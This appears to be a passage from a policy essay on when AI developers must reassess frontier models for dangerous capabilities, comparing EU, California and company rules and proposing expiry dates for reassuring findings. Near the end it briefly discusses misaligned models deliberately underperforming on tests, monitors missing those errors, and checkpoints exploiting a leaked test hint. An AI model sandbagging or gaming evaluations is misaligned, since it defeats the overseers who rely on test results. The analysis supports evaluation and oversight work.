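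A company's most capable models on the market also need an updated report at least every six months. No update is needed if the model's capabilities, behavior and available tools are unchanged since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the reference model on light tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible error. The company may ignore minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. These increases could add up if each model served as the reference for the next, but the code largely prevents this by requiring the reference model to have completed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. If a reference model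 loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped, which is a long time to rely on a comparison that no longer holds.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the Commission released the code on July 10, 2025. The legal obligations behind it took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and companies that do not follow the code can show compliance in other ways. On August 2, 2026, four days before OpenAI's alarm about Astra, the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations by demanding information, obtaining access to models or recalling models.

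OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies these rules, but its wording is looser than the code's in several places. The code requires light tests at trigger points, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" conduct them. The code lets a company skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behavior and available tools "have not changed", while OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". A model with the same abilities but several new tools could therefore need an update under the code but not under OpenAI's version of the rule. OpenAI separately promises an update whenever its case for acceptable risk is materially undermined, which may cover many of these models.

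### California's law

California's rules focus on disclosure. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and lacks the pre-training safety procedures and yearly outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single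 incident of certain kinds.

Large developers decide for themselves what "substantially modified" means. The law requires them only to describe in a published framework how they decide. Google's two-part test seems to serve this purpose, since the company uses it to decide whether it has made a "substantial modification". A developer could instead compare each update with the last release, and ten updates of 15% each might then never require a new report.

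Under a separate rule for internal use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will not normally see them. Anthropic's off-cycle analyses are public and may be faster, but they depend on the company's own commitment.

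SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish under it. If such a framework promises a new assessment after every fourfold gain, skipping one is a violation. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is one-fiftieth of the estimated cost of the computation used to train GPT-4, so damage to a company's reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

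Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to keep them vague or put them in other documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for their legal obligations, so California may not be able to enforce a trigger in Anthropic's main safety policy.

The law's coverage may be a bigger problem than its penalties. The California Legislature defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so small additions accumulate. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, those models do not need a transparency report, however much they improve. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

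### Scaffolding built by outsiders

The rules differ in whether scaffolding built by outsiders can prompt a new assessment.

| Rule | Baseline | Can outside scaffolding prompt a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last fully assessed model | Yes, through the six-month rule |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All models with a public risk analysis | Not by itself, though the next Risk Report can consider it |
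| Google, April 2026 | The last fully assessed checkpoint | Not under the two-part test, though monitoring may lead to further analysis |
| European code | The current case for acceptable risk | Yes, if it materially undermines that case |
| OpenAI's legal framework | The current case for acceptable risk | Possibly, though the integrations it mentions are OpenAI's own |
| California | The developer decides | Probably not, because the model itself is the same |

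Google tries to account for outside scaffolding in advance by testing models with the scaffolds it expects people to use. It acknowledges that other groups may work much harder than its evaluators to draw out a model's abilities. The exception is AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself. For that risk, it may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work. This approach is reasonable at the time of the assessment, but the forecast can turn out to be wrong. The end of a post-training run is a poor time to discover the error, because a model that Google has stopped training might not reach that point again.

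Under the European Commission's code, evaluators assessing a model must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse it. If the company knows of scaffolding that others already use with similar models, and cannot rule out that its own model will be used the same way, the evaluators must use equivalent scaffolding. After release, the company must monitor how people use the model. The code suggests following public leaderboards, software repositories and online forums, where new scaffolds often appear.

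None of this will detect a scaffold that a criminal group keeps to itself. Only a time-based trigger allows for such unseen improvements, because it requires a new assessment whether or not the developer has noticed that elicitation has improved. Anthropic explicitly counted agent scaffolding in its six-month rule. Unseen improvements are a good reason to keep a fixed date even in a policy that relies mainly on more precise triggers.

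Small gains from different sources can also combine. Suppose further training doubles a model's effective compute for hacking, and a new scaffold helps as much as another doubling would on the same tasks. Together they could amount to about a fourfold gain, but a developer that measures each source separately would see two gains below its threshold. To catch this, evaluators should test the updated model with the best scaffold they can find and compare its performance with that of the original model in its original scaffold.

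### When a trigger fires during an open assessment

A new trigger can fire before evaluators finish the assessment set off by the last one. Suppose a new round of post-training produces a much stronger checkpoint on March 23, two weeks into Heron's four-week assessment. The company can restart with the new checkpoint, extend the current assessment to cover it, or assess both separately. The dates below assume that extending the assessment adds one week.

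| Choice | Results available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | April 20, for the new checkpoint | Two weeks of work on the old checkpoint remain unfinished |
| Extend | April 13, for both | Part of the evidence comes from the older checkpoint |
| Assess both | April 6 for the old, April 20 for the new | Needs about twice as many evaluators for two weeks |

Restarting the assessment gives the cleanest evidence about the newest model, but it can keep a company from ever reaching a decision. If an assessment takes four weeks and a round of post-training ends every three, a company that restarts after every round will never finish the assessment.

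Extending an assessment works because some of the evidence carries over to the newer checkpoint. If the older checkpoint broke into a hardened network, the newer one can probably do so too, and evaluators need only a brief check. If the older checkpoint failed, they have to repeat the test, because further training may have added the missing skill. Extending therefore saves the most time when the evidence already points to danger, and much less when the company hopes to show that a model is safe, since nearly every failed test has to be repeated.

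Assessing both the older and newer models is worth the expense if people are already using the older one. Those users need a result whatever happens to the newer model, and the two sets of scores show how quickly the dangerous ability is growing. If nobody uses the older model and the company has no plans to release it, a complete second assessment is harder to justify.

None of the company policies states explicitly which of these to choose, and Anthropic's 2025 policy could have made the problem worse. The baseline remained the last fully assessed model until a new assessment was complete, so every later checkpoint would have set off the same fourfold trigger again. The policy did not explain how to handle these repeated triggers.

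Anthropic's current policy comes closer to an answer. In effect, the company finishes the open assessment and deals with newer models separately. Each Risk Report has a coverage date, and a model that staff begin using after that date can wait for the next report unless it is different enough to need an off-cycle analysis. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 partly so that its teams would not have to incorporate recent developments at short notice.

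Under the European Commission's code, companies do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but they must finish a full assessment of a deliberately changed model before releasing it. Heron's developer could extend the March work by reusing its sound parts, but could not release the stronger checkpoint based only on the older one's results.

The code's exception for an imminent successor lets a company skip the six-month update on an old model if a more capable one will reach the market within a month, so evaluators can move straight to the new one. This is efficient if the successor arrives on time, but OpenAI applies the exception when it "plans" such a release, and releases can be delayed. If the month passes without a release, the update on the old model should become due again immediately to prevent a long gap.

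OpenAI mostly avoided capability growth during the Astra assessment by holding back its largest reinforcement-learning run for most of that period. A company that keeps training should decide before the first trigger fires whether newer checkpoints will extend the assessment or restart it. If managers can choose after seeing early results, they can restart whenever an assessment is going badly and postpone an unwelcome finding. Extending is the best default for checkpoints from the same training run, with a separate assessment for any older model already in use.

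## When a completed assessment is out of date

A confirmatory assessment supports a decision about a system only while it still describes that system. After that, it is out of date, even if the evaluators made no mistakes.

Every result describes one checkpoint, tested with one level of elicitation on one date. Suppose Heron's evaluators report that the March 2 checkpoint, using a standard scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt, failed to break into a test network in ten attempts during March. A manager who shortens this to "Heron can't break into networks" has left out the checkpoint, the scaffold, the token budget and the date, any of which may have changed by the time someone relies on the finding.

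| What happens | What no longer matches the test | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a later checkpoint | The weights | Rerun the quick tests on the released version |
| Someone finds a better way to draw out the ability | The evaluators' level of effort | Repeat the failed tests with the new method |
| Users gain new tools | The system around the weights | Test the model with those tools |
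| The decision comes late | The date | Compare the tested system with the newest models and tools |

A late decision leaves the checkpoint unchanged but gives the other three changes more time to happen. By then, the company may also want to release a different model from the one it tested.

New evidence can also undermine a finding even when capabilities have not grown. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

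### Growth undermines only one kind of finding

A finding that a model is below a threshold goes out of date once later gains carry the model across it, whereas a finding that the model has already crossed still holds as its capability grows. OpenAI's 2026 results fit this pattern. Its finding of Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its finding that GPT-6 Astra was below High in AI self-improvement did not.

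Reassuring findings need expiry dates much more than alarming ones do. When a model fails to break into a hardened browser, the evaluators know only that their own methods did not work in the time they allowed, and a better method discovered later might succeed. If the model does break in, at least one method works, and later discoveries don't change that.

One exception is when a company redefines the threshold, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework and stopped tracking persuasion there. An older "medium" rating for persuasion has no consequences under the new rules. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so its definitions may change again, which could reverse old findings in either direction.

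OpenAI's 2025 definitions use fixed baselines for the High thresholds in biology and AI self-improvement. The biology threshold compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021, and the self-improvement threshold compares researchers with their own 2024 baseline. A model therefore can't drop back below either threshold just because ordinary tools have improved.

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can also be a false positive. OpenAI retired one biology test in which a model identifies which of five candidate proteins will bind to a target. Exactly one candidate was correct each time. The evaluators hid this from the models, but some interim checkpoints inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra still scored 0%, so the flaw did not cause a false positive. If a clue like this had raised a model's score above a threshold, correcting the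 test would have reversed the finding.

Precautionary designations are easier to reverse because the company never established that the model had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with human volunteers might change this conclusion.

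Finally, a successor can be worse at a particular skill. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6% on the protein-binding test, while Astra scored 0%. It is sensible to assume that a successor keeps its predecessor's dangerous abilities, but a company that wants to relax safeguards on the successor can test this.

### Working out an expiry date

The growth rates used earlier to set a safety margin can also show how long a reassuring finding will last. Suppose a checkpoint is below the capability threshold by a factor *D* in effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *G*^*t*. A successor reaches the threshold when *G*^*t* equals *D*, which gives

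*t* = ln *D* / ln *G*

If the checkpoint is 2.5-fold below the threshold and growth is ninefold a year, *t* is 0.916 / 2.197 = 0.417 years, or five months. At 81-fold growth, *t* is 2.5 months. The table is for a company that saved the checkpoint on January 1 and spent two months on testing and deciding.

| Yearly growth | Time until a successor could cross | Time left after the decision | Expiry date |
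|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 5 months | 3 months | June 2 |
| 81-fold | 2.5 months | About two weeks | March 18 |

The finding's useful life starts on the date of the checkpoint because training may have continued from that day. A company that counts from the date of its decision will rely on the finding for two months too long. At 81-fold growth, four-fifths of the finding's useful life is over before anyone can act on it.

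The checkpoint's distance below the threshold is itself an estimate. If the evaluators believe it is between 1.5-fold and 4-fold, the finding could stay valid for 2.2 to 7.6 months at ninefold growth. A cautious company would use the shorter figure, which leaves less than a week after the decision. A twofold allowance for weak elicitation reduces the distance from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold, and the finding then expires before the two months are over at either growth rate.

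This calculation applies to successors, including any update that keeps the old model's name but has new weights. It doesn't apply to the frozen checkpoint, which becomes more capable only through improvements to the system around it, and these tend to come in steps. A finding about the frozen checkpoint could hold for years, but it expires the day someone publishes a scaffold that improves performance on the dangerous task as much as a 2.5-fold increase in training computation would.

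A company therefore needs one expiry date for the frozen model, to decide whether to keep selling it, and another for its successors, to decide whether to keep training or to release the next version under the same safeguards. A customer or thief who fine-tunes the model also creates a successor, but usually one with far less additional training than the developer's next model.

General growth rates can also be wrong for a particular skill. OpenAI judged Astra to be below Critical in biology because it did not reach the indicative threshold on any of four tests. In one, models predict how well altered virus shells will package genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600, so there was no progress between the two models. In another, where models predict how mutations affect a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, which closed a third of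 the distance to the threshold of 0.60. Extrapolating from these two tests would give very different expiry dates for the same finding. OpenAI calls its approach to the protein threshold preliminary, so neither date would be reliable, but the test with the faster-rising score is the safer guide.

### When the tested and released models differ

Developers often test a checkpoint that is close but not identical to the released model. The *Scope of testing* passage in OpenAI's o1 system card lists results for a near-final checkpoint and for the December 5 release. Further post-training between the two made o1 better at following instructions and producing answers in the required format. OpenAI considered these changes incremental and decided that its earlier frontier testing still applied.

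That was probably right for tests of knowledge, since the underlying base model was the same. It is less certain for tests of tool use. An agent that writes a command in the wrong format can fail a task it could otherwise complete, so better formatting can turn failures into successes. Rerunning the automated tests on the released version would be an inexpensive way to find out.

SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra and recorded a score of 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI's run on a set of SecureBio's virology questions gave 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct answers. All three figures are far above the indicative threshold of 31%, so small differences between checkpoints could not change the conclusion. They could change it if a score were just below the threshold.

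Comparisons between models can also mix versions. OpenAI warns that the Astra system card's scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A reader who uses those scores to measure growth since the previous release may therefore underestimate it.

New products can change how people use a model after its assessment. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for Astra, which it had released 26 days earlier. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously may have time to complete tasks it would not finish in a short test. Updating the system card is better than leaving readers to assume that the original assessment covers the new product.

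### Later work on models already tested

Evaluators sometimes discover much later that an old result was far too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a clear example. In the original results of CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts.

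Anyone who set safeguards based on the first result would have badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. But the flaws were test exercises, so the jump doesn't prove that the model had become dangerous to real systems.

A new scaffold does not always make such a difference. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's measurements could be missing much of what models do with tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to a correction in the post, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant differences. This is some evidence that METR's usual scaffold was already good enough for that model, though a large measurement error could hide a modest gain. Repeating a test with a popular new tool is useful even if the result doesn't change, because the original result becomes more credible.

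### A biology trial overtaken by new models

Studies with human volunteers are especially likely to be out of date by the time they are published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

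The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

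On the main measure, completing all three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

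This was weak evidence of safety even when it was new. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial therefore does not show that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no help.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others. They received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, 237 days after the first session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases about 4.2-fold in 237 days.

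The laboratory work took only about a quarter of that time. Publishing preliminary results soon after August 22 would have kept the findings more current than shortening the trial, which was already too short for most participants to finish. But the researchers assessed the results without knowing which group each person was in, and rushing the analysis could have weakened that protection.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models, or of what people could do with better scaffolding and tools. They also expect novices to become more skilled at using AI. In their trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to the models, which suggests that participants could have made better use of them.

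Results from computer-based studies are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some tasks, experts. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that, before the trial, o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial seem to have been limited more by physical skill and judgment than by access to knowledge, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

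That obstacle may change more slowly than benchmark scores, so the trial is still useful as a baseline. Repeating it with newer models could show whether AI's advantage has grown. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold advantage in a future repeat with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold advantage is well outside the range Hong and colleagues considered plausible for mid-2025 models.

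Repeating the study would involve the same delay. If researchers had begun an equally long study of GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, their paper would appear around April 28, 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory study might eventually justify relaxing the precautionary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, but by then few people may still be using it.

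### Lower bounds, coverage dates and expiry dates

Companies warn readers in several ways that a finding may not last. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. The Astra system card adds that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, or different scaffolding could bring out behavior that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers saw.

An assessment is more useful if it estimates how far the real ability might be above the measured score. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. It had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. OpenAI could make this adjustment because refusals are easy to count. A company can't count scaffolds that people haven't invented yet, so it has to estimate the allowance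 for them from past improvements.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a coverage date that shows which models and safeguards it describes, although some of the tests may be older. That date can be 30 days before publication, and the next report can be six months away, so readers may have to rely on information that is seven months old. For a finding to hold that long, the checkpoint has to be 3.6-fold below the threshold at ninefold annual growth, or 13-fold below it at 81-fold annual growth. Anthropic's extra analyses of individual models between reports can shorten the wait if Anthropic recognizes that one is needed.

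METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also dates assessments by the months they cover, listing one exercise for February to March 2026 and another for August to October. Because METR gives these dates, a reader can calculate that four months passed between the two exercises, enough for effective compute to grow about 2.1-fold at the ninefold rate.

A forecast inside the assessment also covers the models the company is about to build. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such forecasts are reliable. Developers usually look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or both may appear at once if the same improvement causes them. A forecast based on the company's own training plans is still better than an unstated assumption that nothing will change, but it should include an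 estimate of how wrong it could be.

The most practical remedy is to print an expiry date next to every finding that a model is below a threshold. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's current policy requires one. A useful expiry statement would contain:

- the date of the tested checkpoint and the tools it used
- the estimated distance to the threshold, with a range
- the growth rate that the company assumed
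- separate dates for successors and for the frozen model
- events that would end the finding early, such as a new stage of reinforcement learning or a much better scaffold

The company would also have to decide in advance what happens on that date, or the finding could lapse without changing anything. Under a stricter rule, the company would treat newer models as having crossed the threshold until evaluators renewed the finding, which they could sometimes do with quick tests.

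A company might choose a low growth rate to make its findings last longer. Publishing the rate lets outsiders repeat the calculation with a higher one. Readers might also treat the expiry date as a guarantee, so the statement needs to list the events that would make the finding expire early. Even a rough date is better than none, because someone then has to decide whether to renew the finding.

### Whether tests can set an upper bound

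Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, even on the day of the assessment. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. A model might also pick up a missing skill from information it encounters while working. On this view, a model's failure on a test is not strong evidence that it lacks the ability, and more thorough testing of the same kind cannot solve the problem.

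If this is completely right, the distance *D* in the expiry calculation is unknowable, and no finding of "below" deserves any lifetime at all.

Evidence can be strong without being conclusive. If skilled evaluators try many methods on a model and the last several don't raise its scores, the model is less likely to have a large hidden ability. METR's result with Claude Code is a small example. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows that evaluators can stop much too early, so they need to report how much they tried and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

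Barnett and Thiergart themselves offer another reply, which is that evaluators assessing misuse only need to find whatever the relevant attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. This is possible in principle if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They can have advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state's experts, and that tests at the time were very likely missing important dangers.

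This reply doesn't cover a model that acts on its own. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human has drawn out, or deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance by calling for a method that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate. This estimate is hard to make when monitors miss most of the deliberate errors, as they did when OpenAI told Astra to hide its knowledge.

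The argument is therefore convincing against claims of permanent limits, and against using failed tests alone to show that a capable autonomous model is safe. It is weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a small group with a stated budget and ordinary tools is unlikely to build a weapon with this checkpoint before June. Evaluators can support that claim with evidence, and others can check it again in June.

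Even the narrower claim depends on keeping the weights secure. If the company publishes them or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the evaluators lose most of their advantage. The company also can't withdraw the model when the finding expires. Before publishing weights, it would need evidence that the model will stay below the threshold even with tools people build years later, and a finding that expires can't provide that.
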